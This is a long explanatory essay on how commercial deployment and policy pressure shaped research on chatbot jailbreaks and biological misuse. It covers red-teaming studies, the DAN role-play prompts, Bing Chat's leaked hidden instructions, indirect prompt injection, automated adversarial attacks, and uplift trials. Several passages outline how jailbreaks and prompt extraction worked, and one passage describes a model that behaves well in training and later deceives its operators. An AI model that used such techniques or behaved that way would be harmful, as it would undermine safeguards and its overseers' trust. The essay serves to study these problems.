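# How commercial deployment and policy pressure drove research on misuse and jailbreak resistance

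## Jailbreaks, safeguards and robustness research before ChatGPT

Companies that offer AI chatbots to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. Some users try to get the help anyway, and researchers who work on jailbreak resistance look for ways to stop them. The field was small when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and has grown a great deal since, under pressure from bad publicity, governments and lawsuits. It is hard to say how much of the growth that pressure caused, because researchers were already attacking their own language models before ChatGPT, some of them for quite different reasons.

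Misuse is harm that a person does with an AI model, such as a fraudster having a chatbot write his letters. Misalignment means that the model itself pursues aims its developers did not intend, whoever is using it. An experiment can look the same whichever concern motivated it.

### How a chatbot learns to refuse

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a huge sample of human writing. At that stage it will continue a harmful text about as readily as a harmless one, so they train it further. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, an AI company, did this. People converse with a model and, at each turn, pick the more harmful of two possible replies. The researchers use thousands of these choices to train a second model, the preference model, which scores replies for harmlessness. The chatbot then produces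 replies, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When it teaches the model to decline harmful requests, it is a form of refusal training.

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. For example, a user who is feeding a neighbour's cat and has lost the key might ask a chatbot only how to get into the house while the neighbour is away. The chatbot might reply that it can't help anyone enter a home without the owner's permission, and suggest calling the neighbour. When the model itself refuses, researchers also call this over-refusal. Ganguli and colleagues encountered the problem early, because a model can score as perfectly harmless by never helping with anything. They trained their preference model to judge helpfulness as well.

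In this process, the model learns what counts as harmful from examples rather than a written rule, and it is hard to check what it has learned about unfamiliar requests. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to guessing the boundaries of a category from a thousand of its members. The model will usually refuse a request that resembles the training examples, but may not refuse one in an unusual form.

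A jailbreak is an input crafted to exploit such a gap and get the model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks work for one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets the model to answer most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons, so it is far more useful to someone with a long project and many follow-up questions.

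Safeguards are measures that stop or detect misuse. They include refusal training, monitoring, access limits, account bans and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. Developers test safeguards through red-teaming, in which they try to make a system fail, as an attacker would. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that obtain the blocked help.

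### Average performance and the worst case

An attack success rate of 1% sounds good, and for most software it would be. But it is an average, and an attacker can try again. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then each fails with probability $1-p$ and all $n$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

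With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To reduce that chance to 1% over the same hundred tries, the developer would need to lower $p$ to roughly 0.0001.

Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker can do better than the formula predicts by learning from each failure, or worse by repeating a bad idea. The basic imbalance remains in either case. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) points out that the attacker needs only one success, while the defender has to stop every possible attack, and that people can type an enormous range of things into a chatbot. It also notes that companies often limit how many requests an outside user can send, which keeps $n$ small without any change to the model's training.

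Layered defences instead reduce $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If refusal training fails once in a hundred tries, and a classifier then misses one in ten of those failures, $p$ drops to one in a thousand and the attacker's chance over a hundred tries drops to about 10%. This calculation holds only if the two safeguards fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, report that the AI safety community has increasingly adopted layered defence, on the view that no single technique guarantees safety, and they ask how far the layers fail in the same ways.

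### Worst-case research on misaligned models

Before late 2022, some of the most ambitious work on worst-case reliability had little to do with hostile users. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), had been writing about it since 2016. He focused on catastrophes, events so bad that even one is too many. He supposed that a slow and careful overseer could judge whether behaviour was catastrophic during training, but that there would be no time to ask once the system was in use. He therefore proposed adversarial training, in which an adversary invents situations in advance, looks for ones where the system does something catastrophic, and feeds them back into the training until it finds no more. Christiano acknowledged that the adversary would probably miss something, and he hoped to combine this method with mathematical proofs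 about a model's behaviour and tools for looking inside the model.

In 2018 Christiano also distinguished between two kinds of failure. A system may make a mistake when it meets something new, and the mistake may happen to help an outside attacker, as a software bug can. Or a system may competently pursue the wrong goal. He was mainly interested in the competent failures, and thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate mistakes in the worst case. Most jailbreaks would count as mistakes. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post from research at OpenAI under Christiano's guidance, also focuses on competent failures, in which a model performs well throughout training but behaves unacceptably on some input after release.

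Redwood Research, a small AI safety organisation, took up a project that Christiano had proposed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system that reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth, which must never introduce a physical injury to any character. A language model tuned on fan fiction proposes sentences. A classifier scores each proposal, and the system keeps generating new ones until the classifier accepts one. The project used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes because people can recognise injuries fairly easily, but nobody can write a program that defines them.

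The team trained a fairly small classifier (304 million parameters) on 166,210 labelled passages, then attacked it in three rounds, adding the successful attacks to the training data each time. Contractors wrote passages that described an injury but still got past the classifier, and the team used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to generate more by paraphrasing passages like these. In the last round, an editing tool helped the contractors find such passages faster.

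On a random test set of ordinary passages, the finished filter missed only two of 2,447 injurious ones. A version trained without adversarial examples also missed two, so adversarial training did not improve the result on this test. Much of the reliability came from a very strict threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. That is acceptable for a story generator, which can simply propose another sentence, and readers rated the filtered sentences almost as highly as unfiltered ones. A chatbot that refused a quarter of innocent questions would be a poor product. Even with so few misses, someone who submitted a thousand ordinary injurious passages would have about a 56% chance of getting at least one through.

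The training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure when deliberately trying to, but it was far from eliminating failures. With the tool, they took an average of 13 minutes to find one in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes.

Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, called the results "a little bit disappointing" in an interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. A few weeks later, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, Ziegler (2022) wrote that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that the tone of Redwood's first announcement had been too positive. After publication, a colleague had needed only about 40 minutes to produce an explicit description of a violent death that the classifier rated as almost certainly harmless. Ziegler suspected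 that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize what the contractors' attacks typically looked like. He still didn't regard the project as proof that the approach fails, because the models were small and the team could have made better choices in training.

Ziegler's other complaint reflects the project's focus on misaligned AI. The filter mostly failed because it did not understand that a scene involved an injury, whereas the catastrophes that worried Redwood would take skill, such as an AI hacking the data centre it runs in and sending its operators false reports. Ziegler thought a bigger classifier would have improved the numbers but taught the team little about alignment. He told Filan that the project's two measurements loosely matched two strategies open to a model that behaves well in training and plans to misbehave later. It could wait for a clear sign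 that it was in real use, or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that training would probably never catch it. For a developer worried about malicious users, a failure of understanding is as bad as a failure of intent, because the attacker gets the answer either way.

### Red-teaming against hostile users

The two red-teaming papers of 2022 came from AI companies and focus on human users. Perez and colleagues, most of them at Google's DeepMind, open with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down in 2016 after hostile users provoked it into posting racist and sexual tweets. Human testers are expensive and miss things, so they had one language model write test questions for another, a DeepMind chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and used a classifier to flag offensive replies. Of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew offensive replies. When they used reinforcement learning to reward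 the question-writing model for success, the rate passed 40%, but by then the model kept exploiting one weakness, and 78% of its questions shared a single word.

Besides making offensive remarks, the chatbot copied passages from its training data in 1,709 replies and gave out real telephone numbers, sometimes a hospital's, as its own. Such replies can harm even people who ask innocent questions, so the paper covers both accidental harm to ordinary users and harm that hostile users deliberately provoke, but not scheming by the model itself.

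Ganguli and colleagues paid 324 American crowdworkers to get an AI assistant to say harmful things, and collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, with four levels of protection. Measured by a harmlessness score, the models trained with RLHF became harder to break as they grew, while the others showed no such trend. This suggested that safety training might improve along with the models. However, RLHF explicitly trains a model to maximise that score, and by the attackers' own ratings of their success, size made no clear difference. At every size, the hardest system to break was one that generated sixteen replies and kept the least harmful, though it tended to stay harmless by being evasive. Every method still let through some very harmful replies. Successful attacks were also hard to count, because reviewers who reread a sample of the conversations often disagreed about whether an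 attack had worked.

The harms in this collection differ from those that later dominated policy. In a sample of a thousand attacks, the most common topics included discrimination, hate speech and bullying, while terrorism ranked much lower. The researchers saw no attempts to obtain malicious code, although the models' training data included some code. When crowdworkers asked about explosives or drugs, the researchers could not tell how dangerous the answers were, and they suggested bringing in specialist organisations. Judging that danger requires some notion of uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already have. Uplift matters most for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

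### Evidence that outside pressure redirected the field

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether outside pressure changed this research: timing, stated reasons, staff and money, and rival explanations.

Research on attacking chatbots to make them safer began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Perez and colleagues published in February of that year, Redwood published in May, and Anthropic's red-teaming paper was out by September. ChatGPT could have made this work much bigger, or shifted it from rude language towards weapons and hacking. But the order of events is weak evidence for either effect, because the models were also becoming more capable in the same years.

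Developers and researchers also give reasons for their work. Nine months before ChatGPT, Perez and colleagues cited Tay, a public embarrassment for the company behind it, as a reason for red-teaming. Developers later set out their reasons in safety frameworks, published policies that require stronger safeguards when a system's dangerous capabilities reach specified levels, called capability thresholds. Some developers also write safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. These documents are useful, but reasons are easy to state, and a company facing regulators has a strong incentive to choose flattering ones.

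Commitments of staff and money are harder to fake, because a year an engineer spends on classifiers or a grant awarded for jailbreak research can't go to another topic. The main difficulty is getting the data, since companies seldom publish headcounts or budgets by research topic.

Some of the growth in this research would probably have come with better models even if journalists and officials had taken no interest. The research organisation FAR AI noted in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that machine-learning researchers had already given resistance to attack a lot of attention, with only modest progress. Much of that earlier work concerned tiny changes to pictures that fooled image classifiers, and chatbots gave the same researchers a new and more interesting target. FAR AI also argued that most alignment schemes depend on helper models to train or check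 the main one, and that a scheme breaks if a powerful model can fool these helpers. Even researchers who worry only about misalignment therefore have a reason to study attacks. Better models also create more need for safeguards, since there is little reason to guard a model too weak to help with a weapon.

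## Public jailbreaks after the launches of ChatGPT and Bing Chat

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it warned that the model would sometimes respond to harmful instructions and asked users for feedback to help improve the system. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* reports that a million people had signed up about a week later. Earlier in 2022, Anthropic had paid people to attack its models. After ChatGPT's launch, anyone could attack it for free and publish whatever worked.

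Publishing jailbreaks undermines one of the easier defences. A company can limit how many requests each user sends, as Perez and colleagues had pointed out, but this is much less effective once users share their results. The first person may need hundreds of tries to find a jailbreak, but others can then copy it.

### ChatGPT and the DAN prompts

The best-known early jailbreak came from a 22-year-old student who gave only his first name, Walker. In December 2022 he posted a prompt (the text a user types in) to a Reddit forum. The prompt had ChatGPT play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", who was free of the usual rules. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), DAN offered an opinion of Hitler, blamed the CIA for President Kennedy's murder and gave an exact date for the arrival of runaway AI. Vice found users getting swearing, slurs and conspiracy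 theories from the chatbot.

Within days, some users reported that the DAN prompt had stopped working. Others reworded it until it worked again and posted the new versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. DAN 5.0 went viral in February 2023.

The first apparent patch came before most of the publicity, since Walker's first post was popular on the forum but got little attention elsewhere. Bad press therefore doesn't quite explain the change, which may not have been aimed at DAN. Walker and other users suspected that OpenAI was closing the gaps they had found, but OpenAI declined to comment, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had told the Post in December that the company was already updating the model every week.

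OpenAI could also benefit from the attacks. Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Business Insider that the company was treating the chatbot as "a data operation" and that users' queries were helping it build its safeguards. This fits OpenAI's request for feedback at launch, before DAN existed.

### Bing Chat's first ten days

Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a search chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, on 7 February 2023 and opened it to a limited group of testers. The next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got it to print its hidden instructions, which included its code name, Sydney, and a rule against revealing that name. Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) reports that another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same instructions by a different method on 9 February, which made it unlikely that the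 chatbot had invented them. By 10 February Liu's original prompt no longer worked. Liu said he would be surprised if Microsoft had done more than slightly adjust a filter, and he soon got the instructions again another way. Microsoft confirmed on 14 February that they were genuine.

By then testers were also reporting very strange conversations. Bing Chat could say things such as "I want to be human" in long sessions, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft responds to ChatGPT Bing's first week of trial by fire*. The article quotes an explanation Microsoft published on the night of 15 February, which called this "a non-trivial scenario that requires a lot of prompting". The next morning, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published an account of his own roughly two-hour conversation with the chatbot. GeekWire reported that the conversation had disturbed him so much that he couldn't sleep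 afterwards.

On 17 February Microsoft limited Bing Chat to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It said in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the model, that most users found their answer within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Four days later Microsoft was already raising the limit to six turns per session, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. By 8 March the limits were 10 turns per session and 120 per day, according to Digital Trends.

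### Three different failures

Press coverage often grouped separate problems together. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023), for instance, reports that the cap followed incidents in which people got the chatbot to become emotional, "spill internal information, or just get confused". A fix for one of these problems may do nothing for the others.

Liu's leak of Bing Chat's rules embarrassed Microsoft, but rules about tone and copyright don't help anyone commit a crime. The weakness that made the leak possible was more serious. Simon Willison, a programmer who had coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022 for text that overrides a developer's instructions, soon described a worse case. His *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat* (2023) reported a demonstration that an attacker could plant text on a website to make Bing Chat extract personal information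 from a person visiting it. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent this, since the user never makes one. The problem has lasted. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes a researcher publishing one report a day on such vulnerabilities, in products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among others.

Roose's conversation showed erratic behaviour, which can happen without anyone attacking the chatbot. Microsoft said that users could have "prompted/provoked" the odd replies, so the distinction between erratic behaviour and the result of an attack is not always clear. But the main remedy was to shorten conversations, which would do little to stop someone who wanted a single dangerous answer.

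Safeguards against misuse exist to keep models from giving real help with harm, and the famous jailbreaks produced surprisingly little of it. A slur from DAN is offensive, but it gives the user no new ability. The incidents did show that the safeguards were weak and suggested that the same tricks might work for worse requests, but this still had to be tested.

### What researchers measured in 2023

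*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) cites the spread of ChatGPT jailbreaks on social media and proposes two reasons why they work. First, developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and an attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict. Second, the model's general training covers a far wider range of text than its safety training, so it can follow some unusual requests that it has never learned to refuse.

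"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" (2023) tested 28 attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the two companies' red-teaming. Most of the attacks failed on most of the requests, but at least one attack worked for every request on both models. On 317 further requests, at least one of the three best attacks succeeded 96% of the time with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success and did not grade its accuracy, so the figures measure how often the models failed to refuse, not how much the answers would have helped a criminal.

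Claude's results also show what narrow training can achieve. Anthropic had advertised version 1.3 as less susceptible to attack, and it refused every role-play jailbreak, including popular ones that worked on GPT-4. But it also refused a harmless request put in the same form, and other kinds of attack still worked on it. Larger models were not automatically safer. Some complicated attacks confused the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo but worked on GPT-4, which could understand them. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. They told OpenAI and Anthropic about their findings before submitting the paper, received acknowledgments from both, and left out the prompts for their strongest attacks.

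*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the best measurement of the patch cycle. It covers 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Most of the 803 accounts shared only one, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The paper also reports tests of 55 prompts from the biggest families, including DAN's, on three successive versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT. The table gives the share of forbidden questions that each version answered.

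| Version of GPT-3.5 (2023) | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

For most of the year, OpenAI's changes had almost no effect on the well-known jailbreaks as a group. The November version resisted them much better, but it answered plain forbidden questions as often as before, so OpenAI had not simply made the model stricter. When the researchers combined the defeated jailbreaks with a harmless question, such as what 1 + 1 is, the model refused that too. They inferred that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard that recognised the jailbreak text itself. Consistent with this, rewording the jailbreaks partly got around the safeguard. It raised the average success rate from 10% to as much as 39%, and the best prompt's from 48% to as much as 86%, usually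 in fewer than ten attempts.

The 41% in the first column is an average over questions about 13 kinds of use that OpenAI's policy restricted, including political lobbying and legal advice. The March version answered 97% of the lobbying questions with no jailbreak, so averages over the whole set are a poor measure of danger. The results for illegal activity are a better one. The March version answered 5% of those questions when asked directly and 52% with an average jailbreak.

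Shen and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI, three other model developers and FlowGPT, a website where people shared prompts. By the time they submitted the paper, only one of the developers, LMSYS, had acknowledged them. They also report that FlowGPT's security team was investigating.

People had to devise all these jailbreaks themselves. In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues, showed that a computer could generate them. The researchers developed their attacks on small open models, which anyone can download and inspect, and then tried them on commercial chatbots whose inner workings they could not see. Of 388 harmful requests, at least one of a handful of attacks succeeded for 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66% on Google's PaLM 2, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2. Without an attack, the success rates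 ranged from 0 to 8%.

Zou and colleagues were cautious about the low figure for Claude 2. Their main open model was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so attacks on it may have carried over unusually well to OpenAI's models. Claude's chat website also seemed to filter requests before they reached the model. The researchers expected attackers to get past such filters, as attackers had done with image classifiers.

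The researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the attacks before publishing. WIRED reported that the companies then blocked the specific attacks in the paper but had not worked out how to block such attacks in general. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, sent the magazine new ones that worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard. "We have thousands of these," he said. As with DAN, new versions followed the fixes, but attackers no longer had to think up each one themselves.

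Developers have long since replaced every model in these three papers, so the reported percentages are no guide to how current systems perform. Many of the old techniques now fail against later defences when used alone, and developers rely much more on classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs. The explanation for why jailbreaks work has held up better. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks a model resists individually can still succeed in combination, and attributes this to the second of Wei and colleagues' two reasons, that safety training covers a narrower range of situations than the model's abilities do.

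### Did public jailbreaks cause new research?

Much of the companies' visible response in 2023 was patching. Microsoft stopped Liu's first prompt within two days, and OpenAI apparently got ChatGPT to recognise well-known jailbreaks. The limits on Bing's conversations are poor evidence that jailbreaks led to research on jailbreaks. They were a response to public embarrassment, but Microsoft presented them as a fix for a confused model and listed them under "conversational drift" in *The new Bing* (2023).

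The same document describes more lasting work, including a metric for jailbreaks, classifiers for the new chat features and a team that continually tried to break the system. Microsoft said it was learning from the preview and making changes daily, so public use deserves some credit. The February incidents may have made this work more urgent, but it had begun earlier. Microsoft started red-teaming GPT-4 with OpenAI in late summer 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and tested Bing Chat against hostile users before opening it to the public.

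OpenAI came closest to acknowledging that public attacks mattered in a 2023 post by its co-founder Greg Brockman, which Wei and colleagues cite. He wrote that releasing GPT-4 into the "adversarial pressures of real world" had been good practice for alignment, and that the company was improving its engineering process for fixing problems. Brockman thus linked outside pressure to a lasting change, though he didn't mention any particular jailbreak or announce a new project.

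The companies' replies to Zou and colleagues were a little more specific. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told the New York Times (Metz, 2023) that the company was researching ways to thwart attacks like theirs, and that "there is more work to be done". OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company was "consistently working" on robustness, and told WIRED that this included a general way to fix newly discovered weaknesses. Google told SC Media that it was still tuning a safety classifier for Bard and had a dedicated red team. OpenAI and Google described this work as already in progress, which may well have been true, but companies also have an incentive to say so when a newspaper reports that their safeguards don't work.

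The case that public jailbreaks drove research is much stronger for academics. Wei and colleagues give the ChatGPT jailbreaks as the reason for their study, and Shen and colleagues' study depended on a year of public prompts. The case is more mixed for Zou and colleagues, who mention public jailbreaks but also drew on a decade of research into fooling image classifiers. They suspected that nobody had managed such an attack earlier partly because language models had only recently become powerful enough to give forbidden answers worth extracting. If so, better models would eventually have attracted these researchers even if Walker had never posted DAN.

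## Biological misuse and United States policy from 2023

In early 2023, jailbreakers mostly got chatbots to produce rude or embarrassing text, while a few AI companies and biosecurity researchers were asking whether a chatbot could help someone start a pandemic. This concern spread well before anyone had good evidence of how much a chatbot would help. By July 2025, every safety framework that a leading developer had published mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025).

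### The warnings of 2023

OpenAI asked hand-picked experts to probe GPT-4 for dangerous answers before releasing it in March 2023, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) describes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the experts put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to search engines, and GPT-4 sometimes saved them several hours without losing accuracy. OpenAI thought the model would be most useful to people with no scientific training, because it could find obscure public information and explain it simply. But many answers were too vague or impractical to use, and longer ones contained more mistakes. OpenAI also noted that making a weapon requires materials and equipment as well as information.

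That June, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described a classroom test at MIT in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* Three groups of three or four people, none with advanced scientific training, spent an hour asking chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses, outlined how a laboratory might produce them, and suggested where to look for materials and help. Two groups got past occasional refusals with jailbreaks they had found online, including the DAN prompt, and the third met no refusals. The researchers concluded that refusal training was inadequate and that outside experts should evaluate large models before release.

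This was a classroom exercise with no comparison group, so it doesn't show how far the students would have got with a search engine. Soice and colleagues acknowledged that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process, and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a similar warning to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he said that Anthropic had spent six months studying the problem with biosecurity experts. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and that models could already supply part of it, but "incompletely and unreliably". His main claim was that, unless developers added safeguards, there was a substantial risk that models would fill in all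 the missing pieces within two to three years. He gave only a coarse summary in public and offered senators private briefings, so outsiders could not check the study. He asked that new models be required to pass tests before release, with priority given to biological weapons and other national security risks. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reports that senators from both parties were alarmed.

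In this case, much of the outside pressure came from a developer, Anthropic. Amodei testified that Anthropic had already trained its models to refuse more biological requests and had built systems to detect users who broke its rules, so some of the work came before any demand from Congress. He also saw research on misuse partly as preparation for misalignment. He considered the danger of AI escaping human control too distant to tackle directly, and thought it might be best to address more imminent risks that could "serve as practice".

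### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to develop CBRN weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) explained that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training can often remove such safeguards.

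The order required the Commerce Department to make developers of these models report their red-teaming results and what they had done in response. NIST, the federal standards agency, had 270 days to write guidelines for such tests. Until the guidelines were ready, the reports had to include the results of any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop, acquire or use. The requirement initially covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

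The order was much weaker than what Amodei had proposed. Developers had to report their test results, but the order set no passing standard and did not block the release of models that did badly. It gave officials information and companies a reason to have some tests to report.

The order also directed federal agencies that fund life-science research to make grantees buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. Soice and colleagues had called for universal screening a few months earlier. Screening could stop an attacker regardless of which chatbot he had used, if any.

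President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (*President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, 2025). The revocation ended the order's main requirement, that developers share safety-test results with the government before releasing a risky system (The Star, *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*, 2025). Some of the follow-up work survived for a while. A second order told officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The US AI Safety Institute had a separate legal foundation, but its future was unclear, according to The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order*.

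The new administration remained interested in biology. Its AI Action Plan supported national security testing and better DNA screening, and Anthropic welcomed both. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, but NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that they may decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as focused mainly on cybersecurity.

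Four months after the order was revoked, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with much stronger safeguards against biological misuse than any of its earlier models had. The order may have encouraged that work at the start, but it no longer required anything by the time of the release.

### Trials of planning and knowledge

The first experiments with proper comparison groups appeared in January 2024. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the research institute RAND, describes an experiment in which small teams acted as attackers planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet and others also had a chatbot. According to Walsh (2024), there were 15 teams of three. They had seven weeks, with at most 80 hours of work per person, and experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale. Teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points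 lower on average, according to the certification company AI CERTs, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.64). RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk". With so few teams, though, the study could have detected only a large effect. The models also had their ordinary safeguards, so refusals may have held back information the models could have provided.

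OpenAI ran a larger study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 people who had studied some biology at university. All had internet access, and a randomly chosen half of each group also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and said it was not large enough to be conclusive. One blog post was nevertheless titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, although the study had not ruled out an effect. Walsh argued that both studies were more useful for guiding future research than for answering the question.

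By 2025 models were doing very well on written tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation where two of the MIT researchers worked, helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems. In its hardest format, test-takers get credit only if they pick every true statement in a list and no false ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities. The best model at the time beat 94% of them, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

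Once models outscore the experts, however, the test does little to distinguish a worrying model from a more worrying one. Anthropic considered it saturated in May 2025 because even its previous model had beaten the expert average. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons* describes the same pattern across most public biology benchmarks. Developers still use the test, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes the questions that need no images.

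Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to write a plan, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. Graders at the consulting firm Deloitte gave the internet-only group an average of 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each plus or minus 13 points, for a reported 2.53-fold gain. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, produced a 1.70-fold gain. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

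Anthropic had decided beforehand that a gain of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that a gain of five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's gain was below 2.8 times, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out a problem. That caution seems right with groups this small. If the internet group's true average were 20%, well within the stated margin, the same 63% would be a gain of more than three times. The fivefold threshold makes less sense, because no model could have reached it in this trial. The internet group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much.

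Few other developers had run anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with running such a trial, apparently not counting OpenAI's 2024 study.

Zhang and colleagues found a bigger effect across a wider range of tasks. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and let some use several leading models from mid-2025. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices had not learned to use them effectively. About 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards.

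Anthropic also began to measure how much its models help experts. In a 2025 trial of a virus-related task, biologists with PhDs did 1.97 times as well with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which 33 such biologists averaged 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it. Graders judged none of the biologists' plans fully workable.

### Is laboratory skill the real barrier?

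All of these people worked at a desk. Sceptics argue that the main obstacle for amateurs has always been a lack of tacit knowledge, not a lack of information. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people find hard to put into words and usually learn by doing. For instance, an experienced biologist can see that cells look unhealthy without being able to say exactly how. If the sceptics are right, a chatbot could greatly improve someone's plan without bringing them any closer to making a weapon.

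Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants worked without guidance on tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, while the rest also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

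This result is the best evidence for the sceptics, but nine successes are too few to settle much. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The people with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after the trial because so few people had finished.

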